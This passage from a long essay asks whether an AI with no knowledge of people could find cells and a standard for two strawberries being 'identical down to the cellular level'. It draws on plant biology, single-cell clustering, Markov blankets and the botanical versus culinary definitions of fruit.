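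We can use the same figures to estimate how fast such a molecule spreads along a row of cells. If each cell has length L, the fluid has diffusion coefficient D and each wall has permeability P, the walls and the fluid act like resistances in series, and the effective diffusion coefficient is

D_eff = L / (L/D + 1/P).

With L = 10 micrometres and the value of D behind Tomkins's half-second figure, 100 square micrometres per second, this gives 20 to 29 square micrometres per second. So the walls slow the molecule by a factor of only about 3.5 to 5 compared with the same fluid without walls. The numbers will differ for fruit flesh, because its cells are bigger than a root's and have different walls.

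A small molecule in such tissue therefore stays in one cell for seconds but in the connected tissue for much longer, since it has to cross a membrane to get out. To predict where a sugar molecule will be in a few minutes, it is much more useful to know whether it is in the connected tissue than which cell it starts in. For a large protein that can't use the channels, it is useful to know the particular cell. The same piece of fruit therefore has a different number of compartments for each molecule, and both numbers are facts about the fruit.

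Even the membrane doesn't separate the cells completely. *Distributing Plant Developmental Regulatory Proteins via Plasmodesmata* points out that the outer membrane lines the channels and continues without a break from one cell to the next. An AI that defined a cell as whatever one unbroken membrane encloses would therefore count a group of connected flesh cells as one.

The strawberry as a whole isn't a single connected volume either, though it has far fewer connected volumes than cells. Paniagua, Sinanaj and Benitez-Alfonso (2021), in *Plasmodesmata and their role in the regulation of phloem unloading*, summarise microscope studies and dye experiments on ten kinds of fruit. In strawberries, plasmodesmata are abundant between flesh cells but rare around the phloem, the tissue that delivers sugar from the leaves. A dye that can travel only through these channels hardly spreads. Transport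 proteins help the sugar leave the phloem by crossing membranes.

The number of connected volumes changes as some fruits ripen. Young grapes have many open channels around the phloem, but late in development 10 to 20% of them look blocked and much less dye gets through. Tomatoes make a similar change about 23 days after flowering. Breeding may matter too, since cultivated Chinese jujubes have many channels at a boundary where the wild, sour kind has few or none. Paniagua and colleagues think fruit growers could one day use such differences to make fruit sweeter.

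Pressure may also open and close the channels. In one model that Tomkins and colleagues describe, the channels close completely when the pressures in two neighbouring cells differ by 225 kilopascals, a little more than twice the air pressure at sea level. Most of the narrowing happens above 150 kilopascals, and a difference of only 0.06 moles of dissolved substance per litre would produce that much pressure. Two cells could therefore change from one compartment into two between morning and afternoon, with no change in their walls, nuclei or number.

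### Muscle, slime moulds, giant algae and wood

Other organisms separate the marks in different ways. Skeletal muscle fibres form when many small cells fuse, so a fibre has one outer membrane and hundreds of nuclei, each supplying the stretch of fibre around it. The slime mould *Physarum* can grow into a film as wide as a dinner plate, with one membrane and an enormous number of nuclei. The nuclei all divide at nearly the same time, without the film dividing. The amoebae of *Dictyostelium*, another slime mould, live apart until food runs out. Then up to 100,000 of them gather into a slug that crawls as one body, although each amoeba keeps its own membrane and nucleus.

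Some algae are single cells large enough to see easily. *Acetabularia* is several centimetres tall and shaped like an umbrella, with a single nucleus near its base for most of its life. In the 1930s Joachim Hämmerling grafted the stalk of one species onto the base of another, and the cap that eventually grew had the shape typical of the species that supplied the nucleus. *Caulerpa* can grow to more than a metre and has parts that look like stems, leaves and roots. It has many nuclei with no walls between them.

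Cells range from about 30 nanometres to several metres in length, according to *Cell-Cell Channels and Their Implications for Cell Theory*. The largest can't rely on diffusion to mix their contents. At the rate Tomkins and colleagues use, a small molecule would take about 1,400 years to diffuse the length of a three-metre cell. Long nerve cells carry materials along their length with molecular motors, and giant algae stir their contents. Without this transport or stirring, the contents of one end would barely affect those of the other, and the test would divide the cell into many compartments.

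Plants also contain cells that work only after they die. The water-carrying cells in a strawberry, for example, lose their nuclei, membranes and contents, leaving hollow tubes of wall material. Its sugar-carrying cells, in the phloem, stay alive but lose their nuclei and depend on companion cells next to them.

| Case | Enclosing membranes | Nuclei | What divides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-living amoeba | One | One | The whole cell |
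| Strawberry flesh | One for each group of connected cells | One in each cell | Each cell, but the new cells stay connected |
| Muscle fibre | One | Hundreds | Nothing, once the fibre has formed |
| *Physarum* film | One | Up to many millions | The nuclei |
| *Dictyostelium* slug | One for each amoeba | One for each amoeba | Each amoeba |
| *Caulerpa* | One | Very many | The nuclei |
| Mature water-carrying cell | None | None | Nothing |

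This is about what we should expect of a property cluster of Boyd's kind, which has no hidden essence. The marks usually occur together because a cell that copies its DNA, divides its contents and closes a membrane around each half produces two more objects with the same marks. Fusion, incomplete division and programmed death interfere with this process in specific ways, so biologists can usually explain the exceptions.

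### Do cells make the plant, or does the plant make cells?

Biologists have disagreed about such cases for almost as long as cell theory has existed. In the late 1830s, Matthias Schleiden and Theodor Schwann proposed that cells are the units that make up plants and animals, and Rudolf Virchow later added that cells come only from other cells. *The botanical multiverse of Peter Barlow*, an account of a British botanist's work, describes how cells with several nuclei soon became a problem for the theory. Biologists fully accepted it only in the second half of the twentieth century, after showing that nerve tissue also consists of cells.

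Channels connect plant cells, which gave botanists a special reason for doubt. Eduard Tangl, who first described the channels in 1879, thought they united the cells into "an entity of higher order" (quoted in *Snapshot on Cell-to-Cell Communication Nanotubes*). In the same year, Anton de Bary wrote that the plant forms cells, not the other way round. Donald Kaplan and Wolfgang Hagemann revived this organismal view in 1991, arguing that a plant grows as a whole and subdivides itself into cells as it grows.

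Their best example was *Caulerpa*, which has something like leaves and stems but no separate cells. The way plant cells divide also fits their view. An animal cell usually pinches itself in two, but a plant cell builds a wall across its middle. Paniagua and colleagues note that plasmodesmata form during this process, so the two new cells are connected from the start. In 1996, Laurie Smith and her colleagues described a maize mutant whose cells divide in abnormal directions, but whose leaves still grow into nearly the normal shape. This is hard to explain if the shape depends on exactly how the cells divide.

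But the cells still matter. Botanists can regrow a whole tobacco plant from one isolated cell, so that cell must contain everything needed to start a new plant. Neighbouring cells can also develop quite differently, so the plant has to control what moves between them. The organismal view applies much less well to animals, because many animal cells crawl about separately.

In 2004, František Baluška, Dieter Volkmann and Peter Barlow developed Daniel Mazia's idea that the real unit of complex life is smaller than the whole cell. This unit, the "cell body", is a nucleus together with the protein filaments that extend from it. During division, these filaments form the apparatus that separates the chromosomes. On this view, a muscle fibre is a single enclosure containing hundreds of cell bodies, and the outer membrane is a secondary structure.

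This works for muscle and *Physarum* but less well elsewhere. Bacteria are alive but have no nuclei, and red blood cells and the sugar-carrying cells of the phloem keep working after they lose theirs. A nucleus also soon stops working without cytoplasm around it, so it is hardly more self-sufficient than the cell's other parts.

The philosopher Daniel Nicholson suggested in 2010 that all these parties assume life consists of elementary units, much as chemists think matter consists of atoms. They disagree about the level of those units, which Kaplan and Hagemann place above the cell and Baluška and his colleagues place below it.

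If Nicholson is right, the dispute is a poor guide to whether physics determines the boundaries. Both sides agree on where the membranes, nuclei and channels are. A complete physical description of a muscle fibre would contain all of them, and the two sides would still disagree about whether to call the fibre one unit or hundreds. They disagree about what best explains growth and form. More evidence like that from maize could make one answer more attractive, but it couldn't change how many nuclei a fibre has.

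### Markov blankets

A definition that doesn't mention biology might avoid this argument. One candidate is the Markov blanket, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in the 1980s for networks of variables. The states at a system's boundary form a Markov blanket if, once we know them, we can learn nothing more about the inside from the outside, or about the outside from the inside.

In *Life as we know it* (2013), the neuroscientist Karl Friston argued that such boundaries are the key to how living things arise. He simulated simple interacting particles and found a group of them with a Markov blanket around it. He then argued that any system that keeps its blanket will appear to maintain itself and to infer what is happening outside. A cell's blanket would include the receptors in its membrane, which respond to the surroundings, and the filaments that push the membrane about.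 *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) calls the separation between inside and outside an "existential imperative for anything". It argues that a thing would not exist if nothing distinguished its states from those of everything else.

Even if this is true, it doesn't help us find cells, because Markov blankets are too common. Suppose 100 iron atoms sit in a row at a steady temperature, and each interacts only with the atoms next to it. Once we know the states of atoms 19 and 41, also knowing the states of atoms 20 to 40 doesn't help us predict the rest of the row. Atoms 19 and 41 therefore form a Markov blanket around the atoms between them, and we could find a blanket around any other stretch. Physical influences are mostly local, so we should expect similar boundaries around arbitrary lumps of matter.

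A blanket also doesn't have to be redundant. We usually can't work out the state of a cell's membrane from the cell's interior alone or its surroundings alone. The theorems on natural latents therefore don't guarantee that another accurate model will contain the same blanket. The contrast between fast mixing inside and slow leaking out sets the cell apart from 21 iron atoms, but the definition of a blanket includes neither.

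Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai raised more technical objections in 2021. They showed that papers on the subject had used several non-equivalent definitions of a Markov blanket. They also gave counterexamples to the original mathematical result, which was supposed to show that systems with blankets perform inference. They allowed that the general idea might still be worth pursuing.

Definitions of a blanket can disagree about a real cell. Suppose a cell took up a lot of sugar an hour ago, leaving more sugar inside it and less just outside, and its membrane has since returned to its usual state. The inside and the outside affect each other only through the membrane, so by one definition the membrane is a blanket. But the sugar levels on the two sides remain correlated even if we know everything about the membrane's present state, so by the definition in terms of mediation it isn't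 one. To make the two sides independent, we would have to include the membrane's history.

Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied that Biehl and his colleagues had examined an early version of the theory, and they discussed which patterns of influence a later version needs. Later versions avoid some of the counterexamples by requiring particular patterns, but these requirements may be hard to meet. Miguel Aguilera and his colleagues studied simple linear systems in 2022 and found that the requirements held only for a very narrow range of settings, and that living things would usually fall outside that range.

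In Pearl's work, a Markov blanket is a feature of a model, and it depends on which variables the modeller includes and how finely they divide the system. Friston and his followers treat it as a real border between an organism and the world. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Jelle Bruineberg and his colleagues, argues that the mathematics doesn't justify this step without philosophical assumptions about which model is the right one. Critics have also accused Friston of mistaking features of a scientific model for features of the thing it describes.

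Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston deny the confusion. They distinguish the scientist's model from the physical system, and say the scientist merely models the system as if it were modelling its surroundings. Their later paper, *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2025), goes further and calls inference a "useful explanatory fiction". It also states that the map exists only in relation to an observer, and that the method works for any "particle, person, or population" with a boundary.

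That seems a reasonable answer to the charge about maps. However, if the method applies equally well to particles, people and populations, it can describe a cell once someone has drawn the boundary, but it doesn't give a human-blind AI the reason it would need to draw the boundary there.

### Why the cell and not the organelle or the tissue?

Organelles, the working parts inside a cell, share some of the cell's features. Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's ATP, have their own membranes, their own small genomes and a voltage of around 180 millivolts, larger than the voltage across the cell's outer membrane. They also grow and divide. As *Relationship troubles at the mitochondrial level* explains, they descend from free-living bacteria that merged with other cells around 1.5 to 1.8 billion years ago, so their ancestors were cells by every test.

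Mitochondria today can't live independently, because the nucleus holds the genes for nearly all of their proteins. But this dependence developed gradually, and no physical event marks when a bacterium inside a cell became part of it. Biologists disagree about where to draw the line. *Cell-Cell Channels and Their Implications for Cell Theory* lists mitosomes, shrunken relatives of mitochondria with no DNA, among its examples of "very bizarre cells", although most textbooks would call them organelles.

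Tissues are candidates too. For a sugar molecule, the connected flesh of a strawberry is a better compartment than any cell in it. For the genetic sequence, the natural unit is a whole field, because all the cells of a plant carry nearly the same DNA and growers propagate strawberries from runners. We could work out the field's genome from a single cell, so the sequence is redundant in the test's sense and can't mark off one cell from the next.

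More of the marks coincide at the cell than at other levels. The cell is normally the smallest unit that has a full set of genes and can make all its own parts, and it doubles when tissue grows. A model without it would need separate explanations for why nuclei are spaced as they are, why large proteins stop where they do, and why one damaged region dies while the next survives. This is good evidence that any capable system that models living tissue in detail will have some variable close to "cell", whatever its purpose.

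The AI wouldn't necessarily treat this level as special. An accurate model of a strawberry would include organelles, cells, connected tissues and the whole fruit, and use each for different predictions. Choosing one of four equally likely levels takes two bits of information, which somebody has to supply.

The operator could ask the AI to count the walled units that each contain one nucleus, without telling it anything about people. In most of a strawberry's flesh, there would be little doubt about what to count. But this description excludes the sugar-carrying cells, which have lost their nuclei, and the dead tubes that carry water, so the operator would have to say whether to count those too.

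## Deciding when two strawberries are identical down to the cellular level

Suppose a human-blind AI can recognise cells, and its operators have told it which doubtful cases to count as cells. It makes two strawberries with the same number of cells, but one cell near the tip of the second is 5 micrometres to the left of its counterpart's position in the first. We cannot tell from what we know about cells whether the AI has succeeded. The order also needs a sameness standard, a rule for which differences between the fruits count and how large they may be.

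The rule has to cover millions of cells. Cheng and Breen (1992), in *Cell count and size in relation to fruit size among strawberry cultivars*, used enzymes to separate the cells in the fleshy part of the fruit and counted them. Ripe fruits of a medium-sized variety weighed 11.5 grams and contained 1.96 million of these cells on average. A typical cell had a volume of about 6 million cubic micrometres. A cube of that volume would be about 180 micrometres wide, and a shift of 5 micrometres is less than 3% of that width.

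### What could have to match

| Property | What physics settles | What the operators must add |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cells | It is a whole number, so an exact match makes sense | Whether one missing cell matters |
| Neighbours | Two cells either share a wall or don't | Whether a mirror image is acceptable |
| Position and size | Cells never stay perfectly still, which sets a lower limit | A tolerance somewhere above that limit |
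| Type | How sharply cells differ in the genes they use | How finely to divide the types |
| Internal state | How long each difference lasts | Which quantities to compare, and when |
| Individual molecules | Small ones soon lose any match | Nothing, since the order lets them differ |

The table includes the mirror image because a strawberry and its reflection have the same list of neighbouring cells. Anyone who wants to count the two as different has to specify that left and right matter.

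Position and size vary continuously, so no two cells will ever match exactly. They also change during the comparison, because each fruit sags and its cells shrink as it dries out, so demanding a match finer than those changes would be pointless. Above that limit, though, no property of a strawberry makes 1 micrometre a better tolerance than 10.

There is a physical reason to ignore individual molecules. A small dissolved molecule that drifts 10 micrometres in half a second crosses a cell 180 micrometres wide in nearly three minutes, so even if the AI matched the position of every such molecule, the match would be lost within minutes. But "cellular but not molecular" doesn't cover anything in between, such as the number of mitochondria in each cell. Mutations are also hard to classify, because a mutation changes a single molecule of DNA, but it lasts, and every cell descended from the mutant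 inherits it.

The AI could work out a default standard without knowing anything about people. It could treat two corresponding cells as the same if they differ by no more than either one changes over a certain time. The standard is strict if that time is one second and loose if it is a day, since a picked strawberry changes a lot in a day. The operators would still have to choose the time, but they could specify it with a single number.

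### How biologists sort cells into types

Two strawberries would hardly be identical if a water-carrying cell in one corresponded to a flesh cell in the other, so the standard probably has to mention cell types. Biologists increasingly identify cell types by gene activity. Nearly all the cells in a plant have the same DNA, but they use different genes, and each cell makes RNA copies of the genes it uses.

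In *Development of a single-cell atlas for woodland strawberry (Fragaria vesca) leaves*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this RNA one cell at a time. They dissolved the cell walls with enzymes and enclosed each cell in a droplet with a bead that carried its own chemical tag. The tag attached to the cell's RNA, so after sequencing everything together they could tell which cell each piece came from. They detected about 21,400 genes in healthy leaves, and an average cell used about 3,300 of them. The method destroys the cells, so nobody could use it to compare two strawberries and keep them intact.

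The next step is clustering, in which software groups cells with similar gene activity. Bioconductor's *Chapter 6 Clustering*, part of a manual for a free collection of genomics software, explains the usual procedure. The program links each cell to those most like it, then finds groups with many internal links and few links to other cells. A setting called the resolution controls how readily the program splits a group in two.

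The manual shows the effect on 4,147 human blood cells. The ordinary settings give 11 clusters and a low resolution gives 6. Another way of weighting the links gives 12, and another algorithm gives 60, six of which contain only one cell. The manual warns against treating the number of clusters as "an objective truth" and says that the best clustering depends on what the scientist wants to find out. The person who runs the program therefore sets the tolerance.

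Still, one group of exactly 36 cells appears in all four results. These are presumably the same cells each time, and if so, they must differ from the others so clearly that the settings hardly affect how they are grouped. An older version of the manual, Bioconductor's *Chapter 10 Clustering*, distinguishes between clusters, which an analyst constructs, and cell types, which it calls a vaguely defined biological truth.

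### How many types does a plant have?

Lee, Illouz-Eliaz and colleagues (2025), in *A single-cell, spatial transcriptomic atlas of the Arabidopsis life cycle*, measured RNA in 432,919 cell nuclei from ten life stages of *Arabidopsis*, a small weed that biologists use as a standard laboratory plant. They found 183 clusters and could name 138, partly by looking at where in the plant the relevant genes were active. They clustered each stage separately, so one cell type can appear several times among the 183. When they split each cluster again, they got 655 subclusters.

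Studies of leaves give smaller numbers, but these also depend on the analysis. Bai and colleagues sorted 15,018 strawberry leaf cells into 12 clusters. They couldn't identify one cluster, and three belonged to the same photosynthetic tissue. When they pooled the strawberry cells with *Arabidopsis* cells, they found eight clusters, and when they added strawberry leaves infected with grey mould, they identified nine types. *Deciphering Cell-Type-Specific Transcriptional Regulation in Tomato Leaves Through Ensemble Machine Learning* (2026) reports 19 clusters among 7,993 tomato cells and assigns the clusters to five major types.

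A stable cluster can also contain more than one cell type. Lee and colleagues found a cluster in the flower that kept appearing when they changed the clustering settings. Its cells were all making flavonoids, a family of plant compounds that includes many pigments, but they were of three quite different kinds, from the flower's skin, the tissue that nourishes pollen and the structure that contains the egg. An AI that matched two flowers by these clusters alone could swap a skin cell for a pollen-nourishing one.

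### How far independent analyses agree

*Perspectives on rigor and reproducibility in single cell genomics* reports that when its author's group reanalysed published data, they often found 20% more or fewer clusters than the original team, and only 50 to 70% of the cell-type assignments were equivalent. Part of the disagreement comes from early decisions, such as which cells to discard as low quality.

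Chance also affects how cells are grouped. In *scICER*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain that a popular clustering algorithm processes cells in random order, so clusters can appear or disappear between runs with identical settings. Their program repeats the runs and reports which numbers of clusters give consistent results. But consistent clusters can still combine different cell types. In one test on cells of known types, the program found six stable clusters, one of which contained several kinds of immune cell. The researchers had to cluster that group again to separate the types.

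Comparing different experiments is a harder test. *Characterizing the replicability of cell types defined by single cell RNA-sequencing data* (Crow, Paul and colleagues, 2018) examined 45 proposed subtypes of interneuron, a class of nerve cell, and found evidence in other datasets for 24 of them. The other 21 may still be real, but a second laboratory couldn't yet count on finding them.

The name given to a group of cells can also depend on the database used. *Cell Marker Accordion* (2025) compares two large databases of marker genes, which researchers use to recognise cell types. For matching types, the gene lists overlapped by at most 0.23 on a scale where 1 means identical. A cluster of human bone marrow cells came out as blood-forming cells with one database, and with the other as cells from the pituitary gland, at the base of the brain.

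Plant biologists have the opposite problem, because many of them use the same few sources. *Single-Cell and Spatial Omics Technologies in Rice Abiotic Stress Biology* (2026) warns that rice researchers take most of their labels from a few earlier studies, so mistakes spread unnoticed. Bai and colleagues likewise named their strawberry clusters by looking up the corresponding *Arabidopsis* genes, but they checked some of the results independently. They used a laser to cut four tissues out of a leaf and confirmed that the expected genes were active in each.

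A human-blind AI wouldn't need the right names for cell types, because it only has to put the same kind of cell in the same place in both fruits. But it would matter if the AI and its operators sorted cells into types differently. If the AI used 5 types and the operators had 19 in mind, it could count two fruits as identical when the operators would not.

### Ancestry, structure, function or location

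Even with perfect measurements, we would have to decide what makes two cells the same type. In *Cell Types as Natural Kinds*, Matthew Slater (2013) notes that biologists have learned a great deal about human muscle cells from those of mice, which would be surprising if "muscle cell" were just a convenient label. But he points out that we can classify cells by their developmental history, structure, function or location, and that each way seems legitimate. Biologists have the same difficulty with species.

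Slater applies Boyd's property clusters to cells, so a cell type is natural if we can reliably infer some of a cell's properties from others. Slater's later paper *Natural Kindness* (2014) gives an example of a cluster that needs no mechanism. An up quark always has the same charge and spin, but this may simply be a fundamental law.

The four ways of classifying cells often give the same result, so nobody has to choose between them. They give different results for the flavonoid cluster, because its cells share an activity but differ in location and development. An operator could reasonably want to group these cells by what they share or separate them by how they differ.

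The strawberry task makes the choice a little easier. The order describes two fruits on a plate, so it shouldn't matter whether two otherwise identical cells arose through different sequences of divisions. The standard already lists location separately, which leaves structure and function. The operators could also avoid this choice by not using cell types. The AI would then compare the gene activity of corresponding cells directly, and the operators would set a limit on how much that activity may differ.

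### Stable states or a continuum?

If cells come in sharply separate types, they settle the tolerance themselves. A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose two genes each make a product that suppresses the other gene. Let A and B be the amounts of the two products and s the strength of production, all in convenient units:

dA/dt = s/(1 + B²) − A

dB/dt = s/(1 + A²) − B

With s = 2.5, the cell has two stable states, one where A is 2 and B is 0.5, and one where the values are reversed. A cell that starts with slightly more A than B always ends up in the first state, whatever the exact amounts were. Small differences between cells in the same state disappear, so the state is the only information about a cell's starting condition that survives. Because we can also read the state from the cell now or later, it is a natural latent, like the room the molecule is in from the earlier pinhole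 example.

If we reduce s to 1.5, the two states merge into one, with A and B both at about 0.86. Cells then differ only because something outside them, such as light or a hormone, affects them to different degrees. We can divide the resulting range of cells into as many types as we like. The two states merge at s = 2, so whether a pair of genes produces separate types is a physical fact about how strongly they interact.

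The evidence for discrete cell types is that researchers repeatedly find the same ones. *Identification and comparison of orthologous cell types from primate embryoid bodies* (2026) treats reproducibility across experiments, individuals or even species as an essential criterion for a true cell type. Bai and colleagues found that strawberry leaf cells closely resembled the corresponding *Arabidopsis* cells.

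The evidence for a continuum comes from cells that change while researchers study them. As grey mould spread through the strawberry leaves, photosynthetic cells shifted gradually from their normal activity towards defence. One cluster of these cells shrank from 13% to 3.5% of the sample in 12 hours. *Arabidopsis* seedlings grown in the dark have a hook at the top of the stem, and each cell passes through it in less than 12 hours. Lee and colleagues found 24 subclusters in the hook, many of which probably represent stages of this passage.

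Lee and colleagues call such stages "states", which are differences that don't affect what a cell can develop into, and reserve "type" for more lasting differences. The AI could run experiments to tell states from types, but the result would depend on the conditions it tried. Botanists can regrow a whole tobacco plant from one cell, so under the right conditions, cells of very different types might be able to develop into the same things.

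Both sides seem to be right about different levels of detail. The broad types, such as skin, flesh and water-carrying tissue, are probably discrete enough for any capable observer to find, but many of the finer subdivisions look like arbitrary divisions of a continuous range. An AI could therefore match the broad types without help, but it would have to ask how finely to subdivide them.

### How many bits does the standard require?

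We can measure how demanding a standard is by counting the bits in a list that records everything it covers. Take the 11.5-gram fruit with N = 1.96 million flesh cells. Their total volume V is about 12 cubic centimetres. If there are K types and the list gives each cell's position to within a cube of side δ, it needs

N × [log₂ K + log₂(V/δ³)] bits.

If there are 12 cell types, as in the strawberry leaf, recording a cell's type takes 3.6 bits, and recording its position to within 10 micrometres takes another 33.5. The whole list comes to about 73 million bits, or 9 megabytes, no more than a few phone photos.

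| What the list records for each cell | Bits per cell | Bits for the fruit |
|---|---:|---:|
| 12 types, position to within one cell width | 24.5 | 48 million |
| 12 types, position to within 10 micrometres | 37 | 73 million |
| 655 types, position to within 10 micrometres | 43 | 84 million |
| 12 types, position to within 1 micrometre | 47 | 92 million |
| 12 types, position to within 1 nanometre | 77 | 151 million |
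| Position to within 10 micrometres, each of 21,400 genes on or off | 21,400 | 42 billion |
| The same, with ten levels of activity for each gene | 71,000 | 139 billion |

These are upper estimates. The order of the list doesn't matter, for instance, and ignoring it reduces the 73 million bits to about 34 million. Recording the cell types also takes fewer bits if most cells are of one type. If 90% were ordinary flesh cells and the other 11 types were equally common, the type would take only 0.8 bits per cell. Accounting for genes that switch on and off together would reduce the last two rows much more.

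The tolerance for position matters surprisingly little. Making it ten times finer adds only 10 bits per cell, which lengthens the list by about a quarter. The size of the fruit matters more. By the same calculation, the small and large varieties that Cheng and Breen studied, with 0.72 and 2.94 million cells, need about 26 and 111 million bits. The operators' most important decision is whether to count the contents of a cell at all, because the list grows more than five hundredfold if the standard also covers which genes are active.

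All these figures are tiny compared with the number of bits needed to describe the molecules. A fruit of this weight, treated as pure water, contains about 1.2 × 10²⁴ atoms, or 600 quadrillion per cell. The list of 73 million bits therefore has one bit for every 16 quadrillion atoms. The standard entropy of water implies that the full microstate would take about 5 × 10²⁴ bits, more than 10 trillion times the length of the longest list in the table. The phrase "cellular but not molecular" doesn't specify where in this gap the standard should stop.

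The calculation also leaves out part of the fruit, because Cheng and Breen counted only flesh cells. A strawberry also has a green cap and achenes, the seed-like grains on its surface. A medium-sized strawberry has about 200 achenes, according to Cal Poly's *Test your strawberry anatomy skills, Part 2*. The operators would have to say whether the cells in these parts must match too.

### Growing two matching fruits

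The standard affects how hard the task is as well as what it means. In an online discussion, one participant argued that nobody is deeply confused about how to make the strawberries, and that the work would consist of a huge number of moderately hard steps. Engineers would start with genetically identical ovules, grow the fruits without a parent plant and keep the conditions constant, perhaps in darkness and free fall. They would also strip the strawberry's genome to the minimum and adjust the growing process until it gave the same result every time. The participant guessed this would take a thousand people a hundred years.

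Another participant objected that growth is chaotic, so identical starting conditions wouldn't be enough and something inside the fruit would have to make corrections as it grew. The first participant largely agreed, and the revised plan used light to trigger each cell division and to release growth hormone at chosen points. It also had to correct the size, shape and orientation of cells at a scale finer than a single cell, because small differences would otherwise become large ones after a few divisions.

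Arithmetic supports the objection. If a cell dies with ten rounds of division left, the finished fruit has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 fewer cells. Small differences in timing have a larger effect. Cheng and Breen found that the number of cells grows exponentially for ten days after the flower opens. Suppose it doubles every two days. A fruit whose cells divide for one hour longer than the other's would then have 1.5% more cells, or nearly 30,000.

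An exact match in cell number would require extremely reliable cell division. Growing 1.96 million cells from one takes almost that many divisions, so two fruits take about 3.9 million. Without any way to correct mistakes, even a 50% chance of no errors would require a failure rate below about one in 6 million divisions. If the counts could differ by 1%, most of these failures wouldn't matter.

The early stages need the most control. Cheng and Breen found that their three varieties already differed in cell number when the flowers opened, and that cell division had stopped by 15 days later. *Comparative transcriptome analyses of fruit development among pears, peaches, and strawberries* (2020) puts the end of division at about 19 days. After division ends, the cells mainly expand, so two strawberries with the same number of cells can still come to differ in cell size.

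The second participant also saw a chicken-and-egg problem, because ovules normally develop inside a parent plant. The first expected this part to be fairly easy, since researchers have already grown tomato ovaries from flowers in culture. But a strawberry's flesh grows from the receptacle, a part of the parent plant beneath the ovaries, rather than from the ovaries themselves, as a tomato's does. Its ovules become the seeds inside the achenes. Growers already get genetically identical flesh by propagating plants from runners, but the fruits still don't match cell for cell.

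Two fruits from the same clone share a genome, the same broad cell types and roughly the same arrangement of tissues. We could infer these features of one fruit from the other, so a human-blind AI would have good reason to represent them. We couldn't infer the exact position of each cell this way, because growth doesn't place cells identically in every fruit. Similarly, the leaves of the maize mutant described earlier kept nearly their normal shape although their cells divided in abnormal directions. So an AI that looked for a natural sense of "the same strawberry" would probably settle on a looser one than the task demands.

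The two fruits only have to match each other, not a given original, so the AI could make the job easier by growing simpler strawberries, with fewer cells, fewer cell types and a more regular arrangement. The plan to strip down the genome relies on this freedom, but it would keep whatever a fruit needs to "still be considered a 'strawberry'".

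## Testing "fruit" and "strawberry": structure, ancestry or use?

The plan is to strip down the strawberry's genome until people would no longer call the result a strawberry. A human-blind AI can't tell where that point is unless it can find the boundary in the plant itself. Botanists and cooks draw the boundaries of the broader category "fruit" differently, and fruit-eating animals have helped to create a third grouping that matches neither.

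### Ovaries, desserts and import duty

Botanists define a fruit as a flower's ripened ovary, the part that contains the ovules. Tomatoes and cucumbers are fruits by this definition, as are the grains, beans and chestnuts that *Evolution of Rosaceae Fruit Types Based on Nuclear Phylogeny* mentions as dry fruits. A strawberry's botanical fruits are its pips, or achenes, each an ovary containing one seed. The red flesh isn't a fruit, because it grows from the receptacle, which *The Role of Cytokinins during the Development of Strawberry Flowers and Receptacles* describes as the tip of the stem that carries the flower's organs.

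Kämper, Dung and colleagues (2022), in *High self-paternity levels and effects of fertilised-seed number on size of strawberry*, counted the achenes on 287 ripe strawberries of two varieties from a farm in Queensland. The average number of fertilised achenes ranged from 215 to 274, depending on the variety and the source of the pollen. Botanists count each achene as a fruit, so two strawberries hold about 430 to 550 fruits. That figure excludes unfertilised achenes, which made up 21 to 26% of the total in one of the varieties, and a botanist would have to decide whether to count those too. The number also varies a lot between kinds of strawberry. *An inbred line of the diploid strawberry Fragaria vesca f. semperflorens* reports an average of 193 achenes for the largest berries of one wild line and cites a figure of 518 for a commercial variety.

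Cooks sort plants by how people eat them, and in 1893 the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether tariff law did the same in *Nix v. Hedden*. John Nix imported tomatoes from the West Indies in 1886. The tariff put a 10% duty on vegetables and none on fruit, and the collector of the port of New York charged him the vegetable duty. Nix sued to get the money back. His lawyer read out dictionary definitions of "fruit" and called two dealers with thirty years in the business. One testified that the trade used the word only for plants, or parts of plants, that contain the seeds.

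Nix lost. Justice Horace Gray accepted in his opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, that tomatoes are botanically the fruit of a vine, as cucumbers, squashes, beans and peas are. But the tariff used ordinary words, and in ordinary speech all of these are vegetables, because people eat them with the main part of dinner and not, "like fruits generally, as dessert". Nix's dictionaries described fruit as especially the juicy product that covers and contains the seed, which fits the strawberry poorly because its seeds are on the outside.

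If New Yorkers had started eating tomatoes as dessert, tomatoes would have become fruit in Gray's sense without changing physically. The kitchen category therefore depends on people by definition, as "footwear under $100" does. It still has some connection to chemistry, since desserts tend to be sweet. An AI that sorted plants by sugar content would separate strawberries from potatoes but would probably misclassify lemons and sweet potatoes.

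Dupré thinks such everyday categories are as respectable as the botanist's. When he began writing on the subject, botanists put onions and garlic in the lily family, but florists didn't count onions as lilies. Botanists have since moved onions out of the family, without changing how cooks use them. "Cedar" covers trees from several branches of the conifers, partly because their timber is similar. Wilson quotes Dupré's central claim that there is "no God-given, unique way to classify" the products of evolution, and points out that rejecting hidden essences doesn't commit anyone to this view, since both could be wrong. In his reply, *Promiscuous Realism* (1996), Dupré allows that biologists may yet agree on a single conception of species, but he considers the evidence against this stronger than Wilson admits. He also thinks that everyday categories matter more as long as biologists have no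 privileged set of their own.

*The Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds*, by Ereshefsky and Reydon, sets a stricter test. A classification must achieve its users' aim, and it must do so because of something in the world. "Canadian permanent resident" fails the second condition, because a government wrote the rules for membership and no investigation could show them to be mistaken. Gray's "vegetable" is similar, because nothing Nix could have discovered about tomatoes would have changed the verdict.

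### Why plants keep evolving flesh

Animals ate fruit long before people cooked it. *Evolutionary Recycling of Light Signaling Components in Fleshy Fruits* dates the first fleshy fruits to about 90 million years ago. Conifers and their relatives have no ovaries and hence no botanical fruits, but at least 20 to 30 million years earlier, some of them already had soft, colourful tissue around their seeds, as yews and ginkgos still do. This tissue ripens much as a fruit does, and its colour attracts animals that eat it and carry the seeds away.

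Flowering plants then evolved fleshy fruits repeatedly. *The effect of gut passage by waterbirds on the seed coat* lists families in which fleshy fruits evolved from dry ones, including the families of the olive, the coffee plant, the tomato and the rose, though some lineages went back to dry fruits. The change often had little effect on the seed. For example, tobacco has a dry capsule and deadly nightshade has a berry, but their seed coats have the same general structure. Even within *Prunus*, the genus of plums and cherries, the stone fruit evolved twice, according to *Origins of the Apple*.

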